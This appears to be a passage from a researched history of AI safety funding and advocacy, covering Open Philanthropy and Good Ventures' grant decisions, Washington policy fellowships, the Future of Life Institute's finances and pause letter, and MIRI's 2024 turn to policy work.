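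Berger became sole chief executive in 2023, when Karnofsky left to work on AI risk full-time, and then worked more closely with the donors than before. In Open Philanthropy's earliest days, staff emailed Tuna to get a grant approved. Tuna and Moskovitz's daily involvement then rose and fell, and by March 2024 it was rising again, especially Tuna's. Berger wrote that the couple would now have a say in some decisions that staff had recently made alone, though he expected them to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree.

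Later in 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would withdraw from "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new ones in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one program. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too quickly, that each new area had taken more of its leaders' time and energy than planned, and that it wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt more committed to. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

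Good Ventures did not list the areas, but Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compiled his own list of those related to AI. The first four rows below come from *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025). The last comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that lost funding.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| The rationality community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning, whose members were among the first to worry about AI | The LessWrong forum, Lightcone Infrastructure, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
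| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded | Whether AI systems can have feelings, how to regulate explosive economic growth |
| Outreach to high-school students | Non-Trivial |
| Some kinds of animal welfare | Farmed shrimp and insects, wild animals |

Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million a year, 5% of which is about $38 million. This was a small amount for Good Ventures but a large loss for the excluded groups. Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that the excluded groups had access to only about a quarter of the total. He had also helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder. He estimated that in its latest round, the excluded groups had to meet a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other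 groups. The fund gave more than $19 million in that round, above its target of $5–15 million, but still could not fill all the funding gaps.

### The grantees' complaints and the replies

Rethink Priorities described its losses in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Good Ventures had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent work, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities' representative guessed that the organization had probably also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience.

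Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley, had started losing support earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* describes a package of $2.96 million over two years, including a final $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and some exploratory projects. After the 2024 withdrawal, LessWrong lost its support too. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's account that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for almost any project that involved building the rationality community, even if there was a strong case for the project on other grounds. Pollock noted that this was much more specific than Good Ventures' own statement.

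In a podcast interview, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his own reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this concern then restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. He said a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to send someone, but it sent a written response instead.

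Moskovitz told his critics online in 2024 that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because a controversial grant also caused him stress and took energy, attention and political influence, all of which he had less of to spare than money. He felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and did not want to find that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He had considered giving money to an independent grantmaker, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He had experienced this in San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin. He had not voted for Boudin, but Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin.

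Moskovitz also said that he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default. He and Tuna had first tried to remove individual grants, but they could not predict well enough which ones they would regret, so they withdrew from whole areas. Berger had described a more deferential arrangement in March. Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave the board, since his power came from the lack of other donors rather than formal control.

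Habryka replied that unusual subjects such as digital minds had first attracted some of those other donors, including Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in more funders. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. When FTX appeared, he had thought the field was on its way to having several large donors.

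Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. His staff would now spend more time finding other donors.

The sharpest factual dispute was over Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund conservative groups. Habryka claimed that it would not fund American policy work even slightly to the right of center. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that this was greatly exaggerated. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, without saying which kinds. Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, and Muehlhauser said it regularly advised more than 20 of them on catastrophic risks. He thought the shortage was of promising conservative projects, and that millions of dollars,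 perhaps tens of millions, were available for good ones.

Habryka doubted that these donors could make up for Good Ventures, which he thought supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. He also argued that few people would start conservative groups if they expected the largest funder to reject them, so Good Ventures' policy might have caused the shortage. Berger later reported that other donors had supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. That is more than the roughly 5% implied by Habryka's estimate, but the total included a new fund of more than $100 million against lead poisoning, so it is weak evidence of how much money AI policy groups could get.

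In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed its position. It was again willing to consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

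## The turn to AI policy after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

Open Philanthropy had long wanted to spend more on AI governance than it could find good uses for. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, explained that few people both shared Open Philanthropy's concern for the long-run future and knew enough about policy. He had also spent hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with experienced colleagues, who could not even agree on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Research might have settled such questions, but he found it hard to design projects that people outside this small circle could carry out.

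He suggested that newcomers spend years building credibility in government or industry to be in place for a possible "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. He thought this period, if it came before 2100, would probably begin between 2025 and 2060, but politicians took an interest in AI risk before 2025.

### Public attention and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

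According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories of its one-sentence statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No Meta leaders signed. The statement contained no date, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It gave politicians a reason to take the danger seriously but didn't help them choose a law.

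Open Philanthropy had recommended two large general support grants to the center before the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records one of $4,025,729 in April 2023. Five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy recommended a final "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations. It did not explain in the grant's description why it was ending its support.

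At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. A few days later, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where the United States, China and other countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said its grantees had contributed to both events, and to the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. It named only one of these grantees, the Center for AI Safety, and did not describe what the others did, so an outsider cannot tell how much they mattered. More broadly, Berger thought that without Open Philanthropy's early grants, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help, and policymakers would have acted more slowly.

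### Karnofsky leaves grantmaking

Karnofsky began to move away from grantmaking in February 2023, before the extinction statement. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI*, Karnofsky (2023) announced a leave of about three months, starting March 8, to explore direct work on AI safety, which he thought he might end up doing full-time. He planned to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release a system if a systematic evaluation found it too dangerous. Companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might later turn them into regulation. Some companies had already shown interest.

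His first reason was that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He did not think this was more likely than not, but the chance was high enough to worry him, and he thought he might help more by working directly on safety than by making grants. He had also always wanted to build several organizations rather than run one indefinitely. He, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him.

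Moskovitz welcomed the move in the comments on the post. He thought Open Philanthropy should spend more on existential risks, partly because the FTX Future Fund no longer existed and partly because his AI timelines had shortened over the previous five years or so. He expected this spending to rise under Berger.

By July 2023 Karnofsky had decided to work only on AI. Berger became sole chief executive, and Karnofsky became director of AI strategy. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that he still thought Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to work on AI safety. He changed his mind in April 2024 and joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he no longer had much to do with grants, but people were unsure of that, and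 he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He also wanted to reach people outside the circles already worried about AI.

One reader replied that the conflict of interest was more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy, because a pause in AI development could cost his family a lot of money. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not currently plan to sell all her shares. He later joined Anthropic himself. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes his work on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on safeguards for more capable models.

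### A nearer danger and more willing governments

Karnofsky argued that transformative AI might arrive soon. Open Philanthropy's staff also made a separate claim, that governments had become willing to act. Legislators might take up AI because a chatbot has alarmed voters, even if transformative AI is 50 years away.

The two claims justify different grants. If governments are willing to act but may lose interest, a funder should support work on policies they can adopt now, regardless of when it expects transformative AI. If transformative AI is near but governments are not interested, the money may do more good in technical research or in standards that companies adopt voluntarily.

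Berger's account of 2023 relied more on the change in politics. He wrote that the degree of public interest had surprised staff, but the technical progress behind it had not. He expected AI to have a vast effect on society "over the next few decades", which is not an especially short timeline. In mid-2024, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example "in the next 15 years". This roughly matched the forecast Cotra had published before ChatGPT, which gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040.

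Muehlhauser said in 2020 that he had no settled list of policy goals. In April 2023 he published a list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, and stressed that the ideas were his own and not Open Philanthropy's (Muehlhauser 2023). He was also an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and held no shares in the company.

Most of the ideas would give the US government more control over the most advanced chips and models. A developer would need a license to assemble a large cluster of chips or to develop a frontier model, meaning one with very general capabilities or a very large training budget. The chips would have security features that could help officials verify compliance, limit their use or shut them down remotely. Data centers would have an off switch. Developers would have to protect frontier models from theft and test them for safety, and an independent auditor would do some of the testing.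 The government would restrict exports of the models.

Some of these rules would fail without others. If officials did not track chips, a developer could avoid the rules by training a model on undeclared chips, and the security requirements would be hard to enforce if frontier models did not need a license.

Muehlhauser's remaining ideas were less intrusive. He wanted the government to fund defensive computer security and particular kinds of safety research, require reports of some AI incidents, and clarify liability when AI causes harm. He also proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competing developers could cooperate on safety.

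He thought that the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who responded to a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He was still partly unsure whether policies would help or harm, and he warned that none of the 12 policies on his list had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. He left out laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI immediately, since he cared more about being able to slow it later, in the most dangerous period. He also left out subsidies for American chipmaking, which he had weakly favored a year earlier but now suspected would bring transformative AI sooner.

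The post *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) brought the list to readers of the economics blog Marginal Revolution. One critic thought the chip proposal amounted to "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and would drive much activity underground. The critic also complained that nobody had ever modeled the fears behind the proposal.

### What the governance grants paid for

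Open Philanthropy's grants mostly supported people who could develop and explain such policies. The table shows some of the larger grants in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and a smaller one for work on standards.

| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship | Training and full-time placements in AI or biosecurity policy | January 2022 | $2,869,940 |
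| Wilson Center | AI training for congressional staff and other policymakers | January 2022 | $2,011,251 |
| RAND Corporation | Technology policy training and a research fund | April 2023 | $5,500,000 |
| GovAI | General support | May 2023 | $3,000,000 |
| RAND Corporation | Policy training, a graduate school, a China research center and a research fund | October 2023 | $10,500,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Risk management frameworks and analysis of AI standards | February 2024 | $713,000 |
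| RAND Corporation | Technology policy training and a research fund | April 2024 | $2,500,000 |
| RAND Corporation | Its Technology and Security Policy Center | August 2024 | $6,000,000 |
| GovAI | General support | October 2024 | $2,500,000 |

The first two grants came ten months before ChatGPT, so Open Philanthropy was already training policy staff when politicians became interested in AI. RAND, a large research institute that advises the US government, then became one of Open Philanthropy's main grantees. The four gifts in the table add up to $24.5 million, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Matheny had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

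Newer think tanks received smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,461,194 over two years for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and two grants totaling $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's policy work. It also gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy a single grant of $2,916,898 for salaries, researcher training and other costs. Support for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, ended in 2024 after a final grant of $423,500 for policy research and advocacy, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*.

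Some money went to technical governance, which develops the tools that make rules workable, such as tests for dangerous abilities or ways to check how a developer uses its chips. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a technical governance program at Oxford. Technical governance was also one of six subjects in the 2024 call for proposals. Another was policy development, for which applicants had to work out policies in enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement them. Open Philanthropy usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, which it would renew if the work went well.

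### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington

The fellowship in the table became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks.

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation. Others worked for two congressional committees and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries.

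Some critics objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had an interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board overseeing the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that paying them through Horizon was meant to hide the source of the money. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had described the fellowship on its own website, including that fellows would help draft legislation. Still, neither organization would tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy was currently paying.

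Other critics worried more about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might take up AI only once. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could study catastrophic and present harms at the same time. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian's worry was about Congress.

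Raji also expected licenses to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. This is true of start-ups that stay below the licensing threshold, but one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have to cross it and could probably afford the costs less easily. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it looked "like picking winners".

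Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the program pursued particular policies, screened applicants for their beliefs about AI or sent fellows to offices it had chosen. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy sought candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, which gives the critics some support. But it also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

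Politico found that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had tried to shape legislation more directly. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished and said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. The article doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for the proposal, but a funder can also shape a debate by choosing whom to pay.

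Berger responded to the criticism in March 2024. He welcomed hard questions about Open Philanthropy's role and said it was trying to bring in other funders. He also pointed to disagreements among grantees. One group had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND had found that current models did not increase the risk. Trump administration officials later revived the charge of undue influence.

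## The Future of Life Institute from research grants to the pause letter, 2014 to 2024

The Future of Life Institute tried to win over the public, unlike most of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees. Its most visible attempt was its March 2023 call for a pause in AI training. The institute had begun with research grants and small campaigns, and a cryptocurrency gift in 2021 let it expand both.

### The first grants and campaigns

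In 2015 the institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. *Future of Life Institute*, a 2016 grant description by Open Philanthropy staff who had attended, says the conference drew in prominent people who had shown no interest in the subject before and led many of them to take it more seriously. Leading AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk donated $10 million for a round of grants.

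The Future of Life Institute's *Our work* describes its 2015–2017 grant program as the first for AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference, about $7 million went to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund more of the good proposals, so most of the money came from Elon Musk. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that the institute spent only $6.4 million in total from 2015 to 2017, so some of the grant money probably reached researchers later or by another route.

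A second conference, at Asilomar in California, led to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. One was that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and people should plan for it with matching care and resources. More than 5,700 people signed the principles, which proposed no particular law.

The institute also campaigned from early on. In 2016 it planned to spend about $100,000 persuading universities, cities and others not to invest in the production of new nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy gave it general support that year but had doubts about this campaign. Its staff thought divestment might increase the stigma attached to nuclear weapons, but saw only a weak link between that stigma and government policy. The institute later made two short films about autonomous weapons, which have had more than 75 million views. It did all this on a small budget, spending $469,000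 in total in 2020 and paying no salaries that year.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts the gift at $665.8 million. That is a value on paper, because selling so many tokens drives down their price. The institute's 2021 tax filing shows a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. If all of that loss came from the tokens, the gift brought in about $540 million.

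Buterin himself estimates that the institute got about $500 million for the tokens, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He had expected it to get no more than $10–25 million.

The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show $150.8 million in investment losses during 2022 and $372.7 million in grants to other charities.

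About half of the $372.7 million in grants went to two related organizations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from the Lightcone Infrastructure that runs LessWrong. Another $25 million established the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organizations. The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 tax filing, published by Siviq, names four directors: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on the institute's board, so the same people still controlled much of the money.

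This arrangement makes the institute's income hard to interpret. Its *Audited Financial Statements* report $21.1 million in contributions for 2024, while its annual report gives an income of about $85,000. The difference is a transfer of investments worth $21.05 million, which the audited statements record as a donation and the annual report treats as a withdrawal from the endowment. In 2025, the Lightcone Foundation supplied 99% of revenue, according to the institute's *Financial Statements* for that year.

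By Karnofsky's arithmetic for Open Philanthropy, the $187.6 million that went to the two foundations would pay for about $15 million a year over 20 years, at a 5% return after inflation. The institute spent $16.3 million in 2023 and $17.4 million in 2024, so it could run at roughly that size for a long time without new donations.

The institute also had no major donor whose approval it needed. When Good Ventures lost interest in certain areas in 2024, its grantees there lost their funding. Buterin's gift was unconditional, so the institute could not lose the money when he later criticized its work. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In March 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, because it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He also thought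 that some of the safeguards it proposed, in AI models and in tools for making DNA, were too fragile.

The institute accepts no money from companies trying to build AGI, so it can criticize them without losing income. But no outside funder can stop a failing or harmful campaign by refusing to renew a grant.

Some of Buterin's money went to a new multi-year grant program, announced in 2021 and worth about $25 million according to Longterm Wiki. It included fellowships in Buterin's name for research on AI's existential risks. CoinDesk (2021) reported that doctoral students would get up to $40,000 a year for five years, plus tuition. The institute chose nine doctoral and postdoctoral fellows in 2022, four in 2023 and four in 2024.

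Its other grants in 2022 included $1 million for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and $1.1 million for a project to conserve biodiversity by sequencing genomes. The institute also invited proposals for research on the effects of nuclear war. Buterin later regretted the loss of this broad agenda.

### The demand for a six-month pause

The institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, to include every key developer, and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The proposed pause did not cover other AI research, including work to make existing systems safer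 and easier to understand.

The pause letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4," was difficult to enforce. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, and developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A limit on training computation would have been easier to check.

The signatories argued that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, while labs raced to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity. They quoted the Asilomar principle on careful planning and said that this planning was not happening. OpenAI had written that independent review might at some point be important before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

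"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for labs and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It also called for governments, at the same time, to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives a count of more than 33,000 signatures on the pause letter. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Geoffrey Hinton did not sign, nor did the chief executives who signed the extinction statement two months later. The letter, unlike that statement, called for the executives' companies to stop their most important work.

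### Objections to the pause

Some critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. It cited a 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors published a rebuttal. They argued that the harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from it. They wanted rules that made companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results. The letter also asked for audits and liability, but the pause itself would have left GPT-4 and every weaker system on the market, so it would have done little about the harms these critics cared about most.

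Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, opposed the pause because they wanted the research to continue. Ng added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that halting a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. The signatories had partly anticipated this objection, noting that societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. The comparison is weak in one respect, because few companies stood to profit much from human cloning.

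Others feared that China would use the six months to catch up. Tegmark replied that the competition was a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everyone would lose if anyone's AI escaped human control. This reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks loss of control is likely, so a government that worries more about a rival's military power has little reason to accept it.

Researchers who did fear losing control of AI were divided too. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built superhuman AI under conditions like those at the time. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data center.

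Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued later in 2023 that a pause could make AI more dangerous, partly because chips and algorithms would keep improving while training stopped. The effective computation behind the largest models was growing about 3.3-fold every six months. If that growth continued during a six-month pause, developers could then jump straight to a model with 3.3 times the effective computation, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study. They would also have gained little time, because the new model would be about as advanced as if nobody had paused.

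The letter proposed using the six months mainly to write safety protocols, so the pause could have helped even if AI progress then caught up. But competing companies would have had to agree on those protocols within six months. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI law from first proposal into force.

### What followed the letter

No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the letter.

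The institute credits the letter with starting a global conversation that reached company boards, legislatures and international summits. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the letter's separate effect is hard to measure because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a subject of public debate, and the extinction statement soon added to it.

The institute's part in the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is easier to trace. It published recommendations beforehand, including a draft declaration, and Tegmark was among about 100 people invited. The 28 governments there planned to meet again in South Korea six months later, in line with one of the institute's recommendations.

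At a US Senate forum in October 2023, Tegmark recommended a central federal agency for AI, mandatory cybersecurity standards, liability for developers of advanced general-purpose systems, and more money for research. The institute's summary of his recommendations does not mention a pause.

### The European AI Act and the first AI Safety Index

The institute's longest policy effort began before the letter. The European Commission's original AI Act, proposed in April 2021, based its rules on an AI system's purpose, with strict requirements for uses such as hiring. A general-purpose model, which has no single use, could escape most of them. The Future of Life Institute raised this problem with the Commission in August 2021, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). Slovenia, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, responded to the issue by proposing to exclude such models. France,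 which held the presidency next, proposed requirements for their developers in May 2022.

The French proposal came six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the pause letter, so neither can explain it. The institute calls its own role "instrumental". It had published research on the question, and Tegmark had testified to the European Parliament. It also ran a website on the Act that had attracted more than 250,000 visitors, and a newsletter with nearly 14,000 subscribers. But many other groups lobbied on the Act, and the sequence of events alone cannot show how much the institute contributed.

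The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this group. The pause letter had no measurable limit of this kind.

In the United States, the institute focused in 2024 on California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions. The governor vetoed it, but the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* argues that the bill's broad support means similar laws will eventually pass.

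The institute also put pressure on companies directly. For its first AI Safety Index, published in December 2024, a panel of outside experts graded the safety practices of six developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. Google DeepMind and OpenAI got a D+, the Chinese company Zhipu AI a D, xAI a D− and Meta an F. The panel judged that none of the companies aiming for AGI had an adequate plan for keeping it under human control.

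Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, said that no current work offered "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He doubted that such a guarantee was possible for systems built as giant black boxes. Russell had signed the pause letter, and the organization that convened the panel had called for a pause, so companies could dispute the standard the panel applied. Their ranking is harder to dispute on those grounds, because the same people judged every company. But the panel relied heavily on public information, which could favor companies that disclosed more.

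### Whether campaigning replaced grants

The institute's annual reports divide its spending as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Policy research, outreach and advocacy | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Scientific and technical education and outreach | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Management | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 |

Policy spending rose by $3.2 million, while total spending rose by only $1.1 million. Grantmaking fell by $1.5 million, and its share of spending dropped from 61% to 49%. Spending on education and outreach also fell. The audited accounts use a narrower definition of grants but show the same pattern. Gifts to charities fell from $9.2 million to $7.3 million, while the cost of the institute's other programs rose from $6.1 million to $8.6 million. Spending on marketing and communication nearly doubled, to $1.9 million.

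Grantmaking and policy work both grew over the longer period. The institute's entire budget averaged about $2 million a year during its first grant program, and its grantmaking in 2024, though reduced, was about four times that amount. Policy work grew faster from a smaller base. Advocacy staff in Europe and the United States cost only about $660,000 in 2022. The very large grant total for 2022 is a poor baseline because much of it was the transfer of Buterin's money to related foundations.

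The recipients changed too. More than half of the $8.6 million in grants listed for 2023 went to technical AI safety. FAR AI, a research organization, received $1,858,000, and the Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for the team that later became METR. The largest grants highlighted for 2024 were $1,850,000 for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and policy, and $1,500,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects nuclear and other global risks. Smaller grants supported journalists and Encode, a youth advocacy group.

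The 2024 list is only a selection, and the institute still funded fellowships and took part in a grant round for safety features built into AI chips. It was still supporting technical research at the end of 2024, but most of its new money was going into policy. In 2025 it went beyond a pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

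## Two contrasting responses: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute had run public campaigns almost from the start, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly did technical research on alignment until 2023, when it made policy and public communication its main work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum and supports local groups, continued to promote general principles for doing good and left people to choose their own causes.

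### MIRI stops relying on research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. He later decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Its last big research push began in 2017. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, thought this push had "largely failed", and the staff spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

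Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, set out that plan in January 2024 in MIRI's strategy update. It had three objectives, and he expected the first two to take priority over the third:

1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users.
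2. Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work.
3. Research: continue some alignment research, along with studies that help the other two objectives.

MIRI's staff had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time. They thought researchers understood far too little about controlling a system smarter than themselves, and that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the hard part away. In a fall 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated the time until AGI, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median was nine years and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person said 52.

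Nine years could be enough for a field on the right track, so the pessimism about research mattered as much as the dates. Open Philanthropy did not share that pessimism, and later thought it had funded technical safety research too slowly.

MIRI's staff had become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many people outside the field reacted more reasonably than he had expected. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

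This kind of interest falls far short of a willingness to halt a profitable industry. Bourgon acknowledged that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but wrote that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. For example, if alignment research had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in time and a treaty had a 1 in 100 chance, MIRI should work on the treaty, provided it could help with either about equally well.

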